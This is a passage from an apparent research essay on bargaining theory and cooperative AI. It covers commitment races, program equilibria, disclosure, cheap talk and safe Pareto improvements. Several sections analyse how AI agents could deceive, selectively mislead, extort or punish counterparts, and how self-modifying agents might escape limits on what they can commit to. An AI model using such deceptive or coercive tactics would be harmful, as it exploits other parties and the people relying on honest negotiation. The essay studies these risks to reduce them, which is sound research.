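The result also bears on an argument by Dafoe and colleagues that when agents all become better at coercion, their gains tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same balance of skill. They think this is most likely for abilities that only transfer wealth, although they add that deterrence often has the same effect for destructive ones. Locking in a demand merely transfers wealth if one agent does it, but if both do, they lose 60 units between them. An ability that doesn't reduce the total when one agent uses it may therefore reduce it when both do.

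### Commitment races

In this game, neither agent sees the other's choice before making its own. If A can instead lock early enough for B to see it and yield, A gets 60 for certain, so each agent wants to lock first. Clifton, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, calls this a *commitment race*.

In Schelling's example of how commitment can go wrong, two bargainers negotiate by letter. Each is bound by an offer on signing it, but the letters can cross in the post, so both can be bound before either sees the other's offer. Being hard to reach can even be an advantage, because the other side's commitment cannot deter someone who never hears of it.

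A race also rewards agents for committing before they know much about each other, which can cause conflict even when only one of them commits. Suppose B would get 45 units from a breakdown, not 20. B would have accepted an even split, but if A has already committed to demanding 60, B refuses the remaining 40 and the talks fail.

More transparency has mixed effects. Clifton notes that a closely watched country would struggle to build a doomsday device in secret, but also that a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. Much of the danger seems to come from commitments that others can verify only after a delay. Instant verification would prevent accidental clashes in the lock-in game, but the faster agent would then always get 60 and the slower one 40. Both would have a reason to spend resources on speed, even though speed adds nothing to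 the total.

After a clash, both sides would like to undo their commitments. Schelling observed that they may still fail to, because different ways of backing out lead to different divisions of what is in dispute, and each side prefers the way that favors it.

### Adding a contract that both must sign

Suppose A and B can first sign a contract that forbids locking and divides the units evenly, and that binds only if both sign. If either refuses, they play the lock-in game and expect 46.7 units each. An agent that signs gains 3.3 units if the other also signs, and loses nothing if the other refuses. A unilateral promise to stay flexible is much riskier, because the other agent would respond by locking, leaving the agent that promised with 40 units.

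The contract reduces waste without removing leverage. Suppose there is a 50% chance that A locks first and B sees this before choosing, and that otherwise both choose blind as before. Without a contract, A expects 53.3 units and B expects 43.3. A would refuse an even split, but both would sign a contract that gives A 55 units and B 45, because each gains 1.7. A still gets more than B because of its chance to lock first.

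Clifton proposes getting a similar result without a joint signature. Each agent commits to carry out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split that gives both more than they would expect from the original game. In the basic lock-in game, any split that gives each agent at least 46.7 units would work. Clifton calls the single-offer version brittle, because it fails if the agents use different theories of fair bargaining and so pick different splits. More elaborate procedures might be more robust.

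### What happens when commitments can fail

In the examples above, a locked demand always holds. Real commitments often give way, and bargaining theorists have studied when such commitments lead to conflict. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) models two bargainers who make demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so.

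In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta (2011) reproduces the main result in a simpler model, where an agent who backs down faces either no penalty or a prohibitive one. If each agent's probability of facing the prohibitive penalty is below one half, independently of the other's, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose q is 0.2, a breakdown leaves both agents with nothing, and both plan to demand 50. If A raises its demand to 60, the following can happen:

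- With probability 0.64, both agents are free to back down. Each takes what the other offered plus half of what is left over, so A gets 55.
- With probability 0.16, only A is stuck, and it gets 60.
- With probability 0.16, only B is stuck, and A gets 50.
- With probability 0.04, both are stuck, and A gets nothing.

A expects 52.8 units, so the even division does not hold. If q were 0.8, both agents would be stuck 64% of the time, and the same move would leave A with about 20 units. Agents therefore have more reason to overreach when commitments are weak, because a clash will probably resolve itself.

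Strong commitments make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Crawford found that equilibria without disagreement typically exist when agents are likely to lose a lot by backing down. But Dutta shows that for any q between 0 and 1 there is also an equilibrium in which each agent demands (1 + q)/2 of the total and the talks fail with probability q². Suppose the total is 100 units. At q = 0.2, each agent demands 60, the talks fail 4% of the time, and each expects 48. At q = 0.9, each demands 95, the talks fail 81% of the time, and each expects 9.5.

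These results depend on fine details of the model. Dutta finds that disagreement disappears if both agents would lose the same amount by backing down, that amount can take any value in a range, and both observe it with a very small error. In that case, an agent that demands more leaves its opponent with less, which makes the opponent less willing to give in. In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, by contrast, uncertain commitment always leads to some conflict. Each agent has a device that, with fixed probabilities, either holds it to its demand or forces it to back down, and both agents end up demanding as much as possible. If each device holds with probability q, independently of the other, the talks fail with probability q².

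Dutta objects that it is hard to see what would force someone to back down regardless of what the other side does. The assumption may be more plausible for AI agents, since a human overseer who sometimes overrides an agent would have roughly that effect. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* adds that the 2008 result concerns commitments that agents can attempt only before negotiations begin.

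How long a commitment lasts also affects the terms of a deal. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model negotiators whose commitments wear off at random and who can make new ones. Both sides start with incompatible offers and wait until one commitment lapses, so they agree late. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur finds that as both sides' commitment power approaches zero, the outcome approaches a generalized version of the Nash bargaining solution. Expiry dates on AI agents' commitments might therefore reduce leverage, but would presumably also weaken promises.

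People do not behave quite as these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum, self-interested responders should have got 10 euros and left the proposer 2, but responders committed to about half. When both sides could commit, they clustered even more tightly around an even split. In later rounds, participants wasted almost no money in either case, but they still lost substantial amounts in the game without commitments.

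Commitment power thus reduced conflict in this experiment, contrary to the theory. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the pattern. AI agents may not have comparable motives, so the result is weak evidence about what they would do with the same power.

### Programs that read each other

Software agents can make conditional commitments that people would struggle to make. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else faces defection and does worse, so neither has a reason to deviate. The players can therefore cooperate in a game they play only once, without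 a court to enforce an agreement or reputations to protect.

The same method works in the lock-in game. Both agents submit the same program, which stays flexible against an exact copy of itself and locks in 60 against any other program. They get 50 each, and an agent that deviates gets at most 40.

Tennenholtz proved a more general result. Programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its *threat point*, the most it can secure when all the others try to hold it down. In the lock-in game the threat point is 40, so programs can support an even split, but also 60 for A and 40 for B. They can even support an outcome in which each agent locks half the time, the talks fail one time in four, and each expects 42.5 units. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't determine which outcome the agents will reach, because the threat to lock against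 any deviating program supports fair and lopsided outcomes equally well.

Equilibria that rely on exact copying are also "very brittle", as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer write in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If two developers write the same rule with different variable names, the programs fail to match, both lock, and each agent gets 20. Cooper and colleagues study programs that run each other instead of comparing text, so that two programs that act the same are treated the same. Clifton raises a separate difficulty, that reading a robot's program does not prove the robot will do what the program decides.

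Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2007), in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, extended the idea to commitment devices in general, for two players with complete information. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple can hire lawyers. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer is the best choice whatever the other spouse does, so both do it and the settlement is amicable. But a flexible lawyer takes advantage of a spouse who cooperates without hiring a lawyer, so the device protects only people who have it.

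The Center on Long-Term Risk wants "differential progress on cooperative commitments", and regards safe Pareto improvements as a promising class of them.

### Do joint commitments favour cooperation?

The lock-in game is consistent with the suggestion that contracts favour cooperation more than unilateral commitments do. The power to lock leaves each agent 3.3 units worse off on average, and the contract recovers that loss. Consent explains the difference, because an agent can refuse to sign a contract it expects to lose from.

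However, consent protects only those who sign the contract. The house buyer's bet is a contract between two willing parties, but its purpose is to take money from a seller who never agreed to it. Kalai and colleagues cite a commercial example from earlier work, in which competitors who all promise to match each other's prices end up charging their customers what a monopolist would. Two AI agents could likewise sign a contract to punish a third unless it pays them.

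Consent also means less if one party made a threat beforehand. Suppose A commits to demanding 60 units and then offers B a contract for the other 40. B's signature shows only that it prefers 40 units to the 20 it would get by refusing.

In larger groups, requiring unanimous agreement can cause conflict. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models players who can declare before a vote that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some threshold. These declarations bind with a fixed probability. Under a unanimity rule, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because a majority can pass a proposal without the vote of a member who holds out. However, the majority could also leave that member with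 very little, so majority rule may offer weaker protection against exploitation.

Some unilateral commitments are defensive. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying the driver does not control the alarm or lock, and bank vaults with time locks. A robber gains nothing by threatening someone who cannot open the door. These devices take away an extortionist's leverage and cause honest people little inconvenience.

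Counting signatures is therefore a rough guide at best. A better test is whether everyone a commitment affects agreed to it without first being threatened. That test is too strict to apply literally, because most contracts affect someone outside them, even if only a competitor who loses a sale. But it correctly excludes the house buyer's bet, which the original suggestion would count as cooperative.

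### Punishment

Punishment raises a similar problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists it among dual-use skills because social norms cannot function unless agents can punish violations, but coercion and extortion rely on the same ability.

In the earlier case, B must hand over its access keys before an even division, and A could then take 90 units. If B cannot punish A, B refuses, and both get 20. Now suppose B can credibly threaten to destroy 50 of A's units if A cheats. Cheating would leave A with 40, so A keeps its promise and both get 50.

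Once they have divided the units, B could threaten the same punishment to demand 40 of A's 50. A would rather hand over the 40 and keep 10 than lose everything. But if A expects this, it will refuse the original deal, and both agents will be back at 20. B's ability to punish therefore makes the agreement possible only if B can also commit to punishing nothing except a breach.

Schelling's advice on making threats effective applies to both uses. A threat is more credible if it concerns visible acts, leaves little discretion, and can be split into small steps. A donor that threatens to cut aid slightly after each misuse of funds is easier to believe than one that threatens to end all aid. Small steps are probably especially suitable for enforcing norms, because they limit the damage from mistakes. If B wrongly concludes 4% of the time that A has cheated, A loses an average of 2 units when the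 penalty is 50 units and 0.4 when it is 10. In this example, though, a penalty of 10 would be too small to stop A from cheating.

Societies deal with the problem partly by limiting who may punish. Dafoe and colleagues note that many people consider a monopoly on violence essential to a functioning state. In a similar arrangement for AI agents, someone other than the injured agent would judge whether a breach had occurred and impose the penalty. This would make extortion harder, provided neither side controls the enforcer.

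### Commitment power without legal limits

Clifton observes that the law typically doesn't let people arrange to be jailed if they fail to carry out a threat, and asks how much would change if agents could commit to anything. Schelling considered an extreme case, a society in which saying "cross my heart" binds the speaker absolutely. If each side there knows what the other would accept, the first to make a firm offer wins. If only some people can bind themselves this way, they have an advantage over everyone else.

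Commitments between people are usually weaker than this. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make them, and noted that even enforceable contracts have gaps. The seller of the house, for instance, could pay the third person a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet. When an agent writes a commitment into its own code, there may be no third person to pay.

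The formal results suggest that unlimited commitment power would widen the range of possible outcomes. Tennenholtz's theorem allows both fair and wasteful outcomes, and in Dutta's version of Crawford's model, more reliable commitments make the worst outcomes worse. These results don't show which outcomes are likely. Clifton also asks whether laws and norms about what people could commit to have differed in the past, and what followed. Answering that requires historical evidence rather than bargaining models.

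Being unable to commit makes people safer in at least one clear case, the secret ballot. Voters cannot prove how they voted. Schelling remarks that this protects anyone who fears coercion, though it also hinders anyone who wants to sell a vote. Legal limits on commitment may protect people in a similar way, by making some threats not worth making.

Courts could keep refusing to enforce threats made by AI agents. But Dafoe and colleagues point out that smart contracts and trusted hardware can make commitments binding without a central authority, and an agent that can modify itself or build a successor may not need an outside enforcer. Any limit on what such agents can commit to would then have to come from the people who design the agents and the systems they run on.

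## Skills of understanding, disclosure and persuasion

Some negotiations fail only because one agent misjudges what the other wants. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers choosing a problem to work on. The first strictly prefers a particular problem and would welcome a partner. The second is happy with any problem as long as they work together, but doesn't know which one the first prefers. The second may therefore pick a different problem, and then both lose. If the second learns what the first prefers, they work together, and neither gains at the other's expense.

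In most bargaining the parties' interests coincide only in part. The effect of understanding a counterpart then depends on what the agent learns.

### Priorities and reservation prices

Suppose A and B have 50 daytime units and 50 night-time units of computing to divide. A runs a live service, so a daytime unit is worth 1.6 to it and a night-time unit 0.4. B runs its jobs overnight, so its values are the reverse. If neither knows the other's priorities and they split each kind evenly, each gets 25 × 1.6 + 25 × 0.4 = 50. If they know each other's priorities, A can take all the daytime units and B all the night-time units, and each gets 80.

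The better trade also makes conflict less likely. Two agents that both insist on 60 will clash when they have 100 to divide, but here both can have 60. But it doesn't make conflict milder. If their fallbacks are still 20 each, they now lose a combined 120 instead of 60 when negotiations break down, because the agreement they miss is better.

A *reservation price* is the worst deal an agent would accept. Suppose B owns a block of computing time that A values at $100. B would sell for anything above $40, and they would normally settle on $70. If A learns B's reservation price and can make a final offer, it offers $41, and B accepts because it still gains $1. The sale creates $60 of value either way, so A's knowledge only moves $29 from B to A. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) starts from the same observation, that a party will leave its counterpart only the minimum if it sets the terms and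 learns what kind of counterpart it faces.

A negotiator who knows both the counterpart's priorities and its fallback can leave the counterpart worse off than one who knows neither. In the day-and-night example, suppose A knows B's priorities and B's fallback of 20. A can then offer to take all the daytime units and 37 of the night-time ones. That gives A 94.8 and B 20.8, whereas B would get 50 from an uninformed even split.

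Learning a reservation price can also prevent conflict. In the earlier example of private information, B's fallback was either 20 (weak) or 60 (strong), and A, with a fallback of 20, made one final offer. If B is weak half the time, an uninformed A offers just over 20, and the talks fail whenever B is strong. If A can tell which B it faces, it offers a strong B just over 60. A's average payoff rises from 50 to 60, and B loses nothing. But if B is weak only a quarter of the time, an uninformed A offers 60 to everyone and the talks never fail. Being able to tell which B it faces then only lets A give a weak B 20 instead of 60. Whether this ability prevents conflict or only adds leverage therefore depends on how common weak counterparts are.

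Knowledge of a counterpart's weaknesses instead has its effect through the conflict payoffs, because it lets an agent threaten to make a breakdown worse for the other side.

*Theory of mind* is the ability to reason about what others think, want and feel. The Cooperative AI Foundation classes it as dual-use because it helps with manipulation and deception as well as cooperation. More of it can even undermine cooperation directly. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times. Defecting in the last round carries no penalty, so the players have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Players reach this conclusion only if they can follow each other's reasoning through as many steps as there are rounds, so those with less insight may go on cooperating.

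### What private information costs

Bargainers could avoid many failures by telling each other their reservation prices, but each gains by exaggerating. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can fully overcome this problem. They considered a buyer and a seller of a single object, each of whom knows their own value for the object but has only a probability distribution for the other's. The two ranges of possible values overlap, so a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.

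Ideally, the object would change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, neither side could gain by misrepresenting its value, neither would expect to lose by taking part, and no outsider would have to subsidise the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that these conditions cannot all be met. Their result covers every kind of haggling because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, one can imagine a coordinator who asks both sides for their values and then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Honesty is optimal because the coordinator then does what each side would have chosen to do itself, and the outcome is the same as in the original game.

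Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an object at an amount equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Carrying out every worthwhile trade would create $16.67 on average. But a buyer who values the object at $80 can pretend to value it at $60, so the rules must leave an honest buyer with at least as much as it could get by pretending. To give both sides enough reason to be honest, the buyer and the seller must each gain $16.67 on average. The trades produce only half of that total, so an outsider would have to supply the other $16.67.

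Without a subsidy, the best possible rules lead to a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In a simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus $8.33. A seller with a value of $40 therefore asks for $51.67 and a buyer with a value of $60 offers $48.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the trades with the smallest gains, so the loss is about 16% of the possible total.

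The theorem depends on its assumptions. For example, if the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that money is worth the same to traders however much they have, and finds that efficient trade is possible if preferences don't respond too strongly to private information. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) finds that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information destroys at most half of the possible gains.

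With a single good, the impossibility of truthful bilateral trade disappears if an outsider fixes the price and only trades that both sides accept at that price count as worthwhile. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility returns when agents trade several units or several kinds of good.

### Proving facts and detecting lies

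Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders can only assert their values. Suppose instead that an agent can read its counterpart's reservation price, perhaps from the counterpart's code or past behaviour. The following effects in the $0 to $100 example assume that two informed agents split the gains evenly and that, if only one is informed, it makes a final offer.

| Who can read the other's reservation price | A's average gain | B's average gain | Common gain | Transfer to A |
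|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (best possible rules) | $7.03 | $7.03 | – | – |
| Both | $8.33 | $8.33 | $1.30 | $0 |
| Only A | $16.67 | $0 | $1.30 | $8.33 |

Every worthwhile trade now happens, whether one agent has the skill or both do. A researcher who measured only the rate of agreement would give both cases a perfect score, even though B loses everything in one of them.

Lie detection is weaker than this, because B can decline to answer. Whether silence protects B depends on how the agents divide the gains. Suppose they split any known surplus evenly, as in the Nash solution. If B proves that its fallback is 60, it gets 70, so B will offer the proof whenever its fallback is that strong. If B offers no proof, A can infer that B's fallback is weak. Economists call this *unravelling*. Under a range of conditions, agents that can prove their private information end up acting as if everyone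 knew it.

If A would instead hold B to its minimum whatever A learned, B would gain nothing by speaking. *From Design to Disclosure* studies this case and finds that an informed party may do well by choosing what to disclose. In some equilibria, however, that party does worse than it would with no evidence to disclose.

### Disclosing on conditions

Proving a claim can also reveal more than the prover intends. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. It can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also find the weak point.

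Suppose the territory is worth 100, a strong country 2 wins a war 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, and war takes 10 from each side. Country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, so it offers 20, the least a weak country 2 would accept. A strong country 2 refuses and fights, which leaves it with 60 on average and country 1 with 20. If it admitted inspectors, country 1 would offer 60 but would then attack the weak point. If the attack takes 25 from country 2, disclosure leaves it with 35. It therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

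DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is *conditional disclosure*. Country 2 admits inspectors if and only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 70 and to leave the weak point alone. Country 2 then gets 70 and country 1 gets 30, which is 10 more for each than war would bring. If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough. AI agents may often be unable to do this, for instance if proving anything means sharing the full parameters of a neural network.

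Disclosure can also fail when there is no weak point. In another of their examples, two firms bid for a prize, and both pay their bids whether they win or lose. Each firm privately knows its valuation *s*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation and each bids *s*²/2, so the two bids together equal, on average, half of what the prize is worth to the winner. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher valuation can win with a tiny bid, which removes almost all of this cost.

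DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure if the others punished it. These include every efficient outcome, even where Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out efficiency for agents that can't verify each other's claims. But like Tennenholtz's theorem, the result doesn't determine the split. Any division that gives a strong country 2 between 60 and 80 is better for both countries than war, and they could still fight over which to choose.

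The practical requirements are hard to meet. An agent that shares its source code to prove a commitment may also reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other's full code and report only the agreed outputs, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else. They acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for this, and that agents from developers who don't coordinate may be unable to read each other's commitments.

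### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* needs no such mechanisms, because its messages don't directly affect payoffs and don't prove anything. It works well when the speaker has no reason to lie. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who hunts the stag alone does worse than one who hunts a hare. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, a hunter should choose the stag only if it thinks its partner is at least 55% likely to do the same. Saying "stag" can be enough to get both to choose it, since a speaker who expects to be believed will want to hunt the stag. In Chicken, each driver wants the other to believe that it will drive straight, so both say they will and the messages carry no information.

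Dafoe and colleagues argue that cheap talk favours cooperation because listeners can ignore a channel that doesn't reward them. They cite *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in two games where everyone does worse if all are greedy. The agents could send each other symbols with no fixed meaning, and a sender earned a reward when its message changed what others did. Jaques and colleagues reasoned that this reward couldn't encourage manipulation, because a message would change a listener's behaviour only if it helped that listener. Listeners could ignore any message, and training rewarded their actions only for their own success in the game.

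The results fit this reasoning. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more for most of the training, and agents more influenced by messages tended to earn more themselves. But in one game, the best results came when senders were trained to write messages with no weight on their own success in the game. Those senders had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, so the experiment is a weak test of how a listener fares against a self-interested liar.

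The example with a weak or strong B is a harder test. Suppose B is equally likely to be either and can tell A which it is. A averages 60 if every B is honest, because it always makes the right offer, and 50 if it ignores all messages. If 40% of weak agents claim to be strong, an A that believes them averages 52. That is still more than 50, so A should keep listening, even though it loses an average of 8 units to liars. B also benefits from the channel, averaging 48 with it and 40 without it. Being free to ignore messages therefore limits A's losses but doesn't prevent liars from exploiting it.

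If 60% of weak agents lie, A averages 48 units and should ignore claims of strength. A can't see this directly from its own results, because it gets 40 units whether a claim is honest or a successful lie. It could find out by occasionally making low offers to agents that claim to be strong, at the risk of a breakdown when the claim is true. A learning agent would in effect run this test over millions of training rounds with the same senders, but an agent that meets a stranger only once can't.

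Current AI agents don't seem to check each other's factual claims even when they could. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked for different people or organisations. In some scenarios the agents shared a goal, and in others they were opponents, such as a buyer and a seller. No agent went back to a source on its own initiative to test another's factual claim. Agents sometimes reran a calculation, and they often did nothing when they noticed a contradiction.

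This is evidence of what agents tend to do more than of what they can do, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the communication protocol could do the checking instead. Still, the evidence contradicts the premise for now. Cheap talk probably favours cooperation among agents that meet repeatedly and check what they hear, but the argument gives little reason to expect the same of agents that do neither.

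### Persuasion and deception

A persuasive agent can prevent conflict by pointing out a trade that the other side has missed. It can also steer the other side using only true statements. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) analyses a cautious player who judges each option by its worst possible outcome. The other player truthfully reveals how it would respond to one of the options. This raises the payoff that the cautious player can count on from that option, so the cautious player switches to it, and the other player gets 3 instead of 2.

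The listener can lose from such a message even if it is true. Suppose a buyer compares two suppliers that guarantee it 30 and 40 units but would actually deliver 60 and 70. A broker who earns more from the first supplier proves that it will deliver 60 and says nothing about what the second will deliver. The buyer switches to the first and gets 60 units instead of 70.

Such selective honesty can be very effective. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies conditions under which a speaker who only withholds provable facts does as well as one who can commit in advance to the best possible disclosure plan. In Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego's *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, a speaker's ability to commit has opposite effects on how much information reaches listeners, depending on whether they can verify it. Their laboratory subjects broadly followed this pattern.

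Deception changes what the other side believes about the conflict payoffs without changing the payoffs themselves. A weak B that passes for strong takes 40 units from A, and the talks don't break down. Value is lost when deception spreads, because A then stops believing agents that really are strong, and its talks with them fail. Deception about priorities also destroys value. If both agents in the day-and-night example pretend to value all hours equally, they split everything evenly and lose a combined 60 units.

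### The skills compared

The table sets these skills beside the commitment skills.

| Skill | Effect on conflict | Effect on leverage | Condition on which its class depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling preferences | Fewer misjudged offers | Rises if only one agent can do it | Whether the agent learns priorities or reservation prices |
| Finding better trades | Rarer, because more demands are compatible | Little by itself | Who decides how to divide the gain |
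| Proving private facts | Rarer where agents misjudge each other's fallbacks | May rise or fall for the agent that discloses | Whether the proof exposes anything else |
| Conditional disclosure | Rarer | Depends on the terms | Whether agents can verify each other's commitments |
| Detecting lies | Rarer | Rises if only one agent can do it | Whether the other side can safely stay silent |
| Cheap talk | Rarer where interests mostly coincide | Rises for liars whom others believe | Whether listeners can tell when listening doesn't pay |
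| Persuasion | Rarer if it points to real joint gains | Rises for a selective speaker | Whether listeners can find out what the speaker left out |
| Deception | More frequent once honest claims lose credibility | Rises while others believe it | Whether the target is a bargainer or an extortionist |
| Locking in a demand | More frequent if both agents can do it | Rises if only one can | Whether the other side sees the commitment in time |
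| Conditional commitment | Rarer or more frequent | Can support fair or lopsided splits | What triggers the commitment |
| Joint contracts | Rarer among those who sign | Can rise against outsiders | Whether everyone affected agreed without a threat |
| Punishment | Rarer if only breaches trigger it | Rises if its holder can use it freely | Who decides that a breach has occurred |

Finding better trades and conditional disclosure come closest to being skills that reduce the losses from conflict, while deception and locking in a demand come closest to being skills that add leverage. Even so, the effects of these skills depend on the circumstances. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side observes the move with even slight noise, so locking in a demand may add no leverage. Deception can also be defensive, as Schelling's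 truck signs about the lock would deter robbers even if false.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of 27 agent properties is broader than the table. Tilli, who drew up the list, does not call any of the properties desirable in itself. They are grouped into motivation, modelling of oneself and others, communication and commitments, behaviour towards norms, and strategic intelligence. Many are propensities that the table leaves out, such as altruism or a wish to end up better off than others, and these could determine how an agent uses any skill in the table. According to the foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a propensity such as punitiveness can itself help or harm, depending on the context.

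However, some entries on the list are too broad for bargaining skills. "Theory of mind" covers knowledge of both priorities and reservation prices, although knowing priorities can create a better trade and knowing reservation prices may only move the price. Tilli expects that researchers will have to divide some properties further when they test them. Her entry on transparency is a start, since it covers an agent's ability to share or protect private information and keep parts of a negotiation separate. Country 2 lacked this ability when it could not prove its strength without exposing its weak point.

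*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (Tilli, 2026) separates properties that a tester can observe in one agent alone from those that appear only in relation to other agents. Most of the conditions in the table are of the second kind, so testing an agent alone would not reveal which class its skills belong to. Tilli also observes that commercial incentives to build some properties are strong and the prospects for regulating them are limited, so the practical question may be how to reduce the risks of agents that have them. Some of the conditions in the table suggest ways to do this. For example, developers could give both sides of a negotiation the same lie-detection tools, or build fact-checking into the protocols that agents use.

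## Safe Pareto improvements: cheaper conflict with unchanged demands

Safe Pareto improvements are meant to make conflict less harmful without tempting agents to demand more. The agents arrange for failed talks to do less damage, but commit to bargaining as if the damage would be as great as before. If the commitment works, they lose less when talks fail, and neither gains at the other's expense. They are therefore the clearest candidate for a skill that reduces the harm of conflict without adding leverage.

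### The lock-in game with milder conflict

In the lock-in game, two agents that both lock in a demand for 60 units clash and get 20 each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent locks in its demand a third of the time and gets 46.7 units on average.

Suppose a new arrangement lets each agent keep 40 units after a clash. If both still lock one time in three, they still clash one time in nine, and each gets 48.9 units on average.

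But the arrangement also changes the incentive to lock. If each agent gets *c* units from a clash instead of 20, then by the earlier calculation each locks with probability 10/(50 − *c*), which is one half at *c* = 30 and reaches 1 at *c* = 40. When *c* = 40, locking against a locked counterpart yields the same 40 as giving in, so an agent risks nothing by locking and may win 60. In the symmetric equilibrium both agents always lock, and each gets 40.

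The arrangement reduces what the agents jointly lose in a clash from 60 units to 20, but it leaves both worse off than they would be without it. Smaller reductions also do harm. At *c* = 30, for example, each agent expects 45 units. The equilibria in which only one agent locks still exist.

### Delegates who bargain as if nothing had changed

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how to prevent this when someone else does the bargaining. In the paper's example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or refrain, and each can send its army or only its leader. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so by default both arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one demands it, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. Two unarmed countries that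 both demand the desert also get 1 each, because no war follows.

Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. The parliaments can agree to tell their commissions to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as in the armed version, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise the other country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

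Oesterheld and Conitzer call a modified game a safe Pareto improvement on the original if every player is certain to get at least as much from it as from the original. Their proof assumes that the delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The parliaments don't need to estimate how likely war is. This matters because if each side expects the other to back down, no fixed compromise looks attractive to both.

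The owners of A and B could use the same method by letting the agents keep 40 units after a clash but rewarding them as if they had kept 20. The agents would still lock one time in three, and each owner would expect 48.9 units.

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a more general definition that doesn't require delegates. Let *p* stand for the programs, or conditional commitments, that the agents would follow when bargaining. A safe Pareto improvement is a transformation *f* such that, for every *p* in some set, all agents do at least as well when they follow *f*(*p*) as when they follow *p*. The definition compares *f*(*p*) only with *p* and doesn't restrict how the agents chose *p*.

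### Simulated conflict

In the earlier example, two evenly matched sides avoided a fight by drawing lots, with each side's chance in the draw equal to its chance of winning the fight. Suppose instead that two countries dispute a territory worth 100, war costs each side 30, and the weaker country would win only 20% of the time. The weaker country expects 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10 from fighting, so it surrenders and gets nothing.

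If a simulated war replaces the real one, the weaker country expects 20 from fighting and no longer surrenders. The stronger country's expected payoff falls from 100 to 80. The weaker country would have surrendered without a war, so the simulation prevents no damage and only transfers 20 units.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's version avoids this transfer because the countries keep their original demands and use the simulator only if the talks fail. The weaker country therefore still surrenders, so it gains nothing from this version and the stronger country has no reason to object.

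### Surrogate goals

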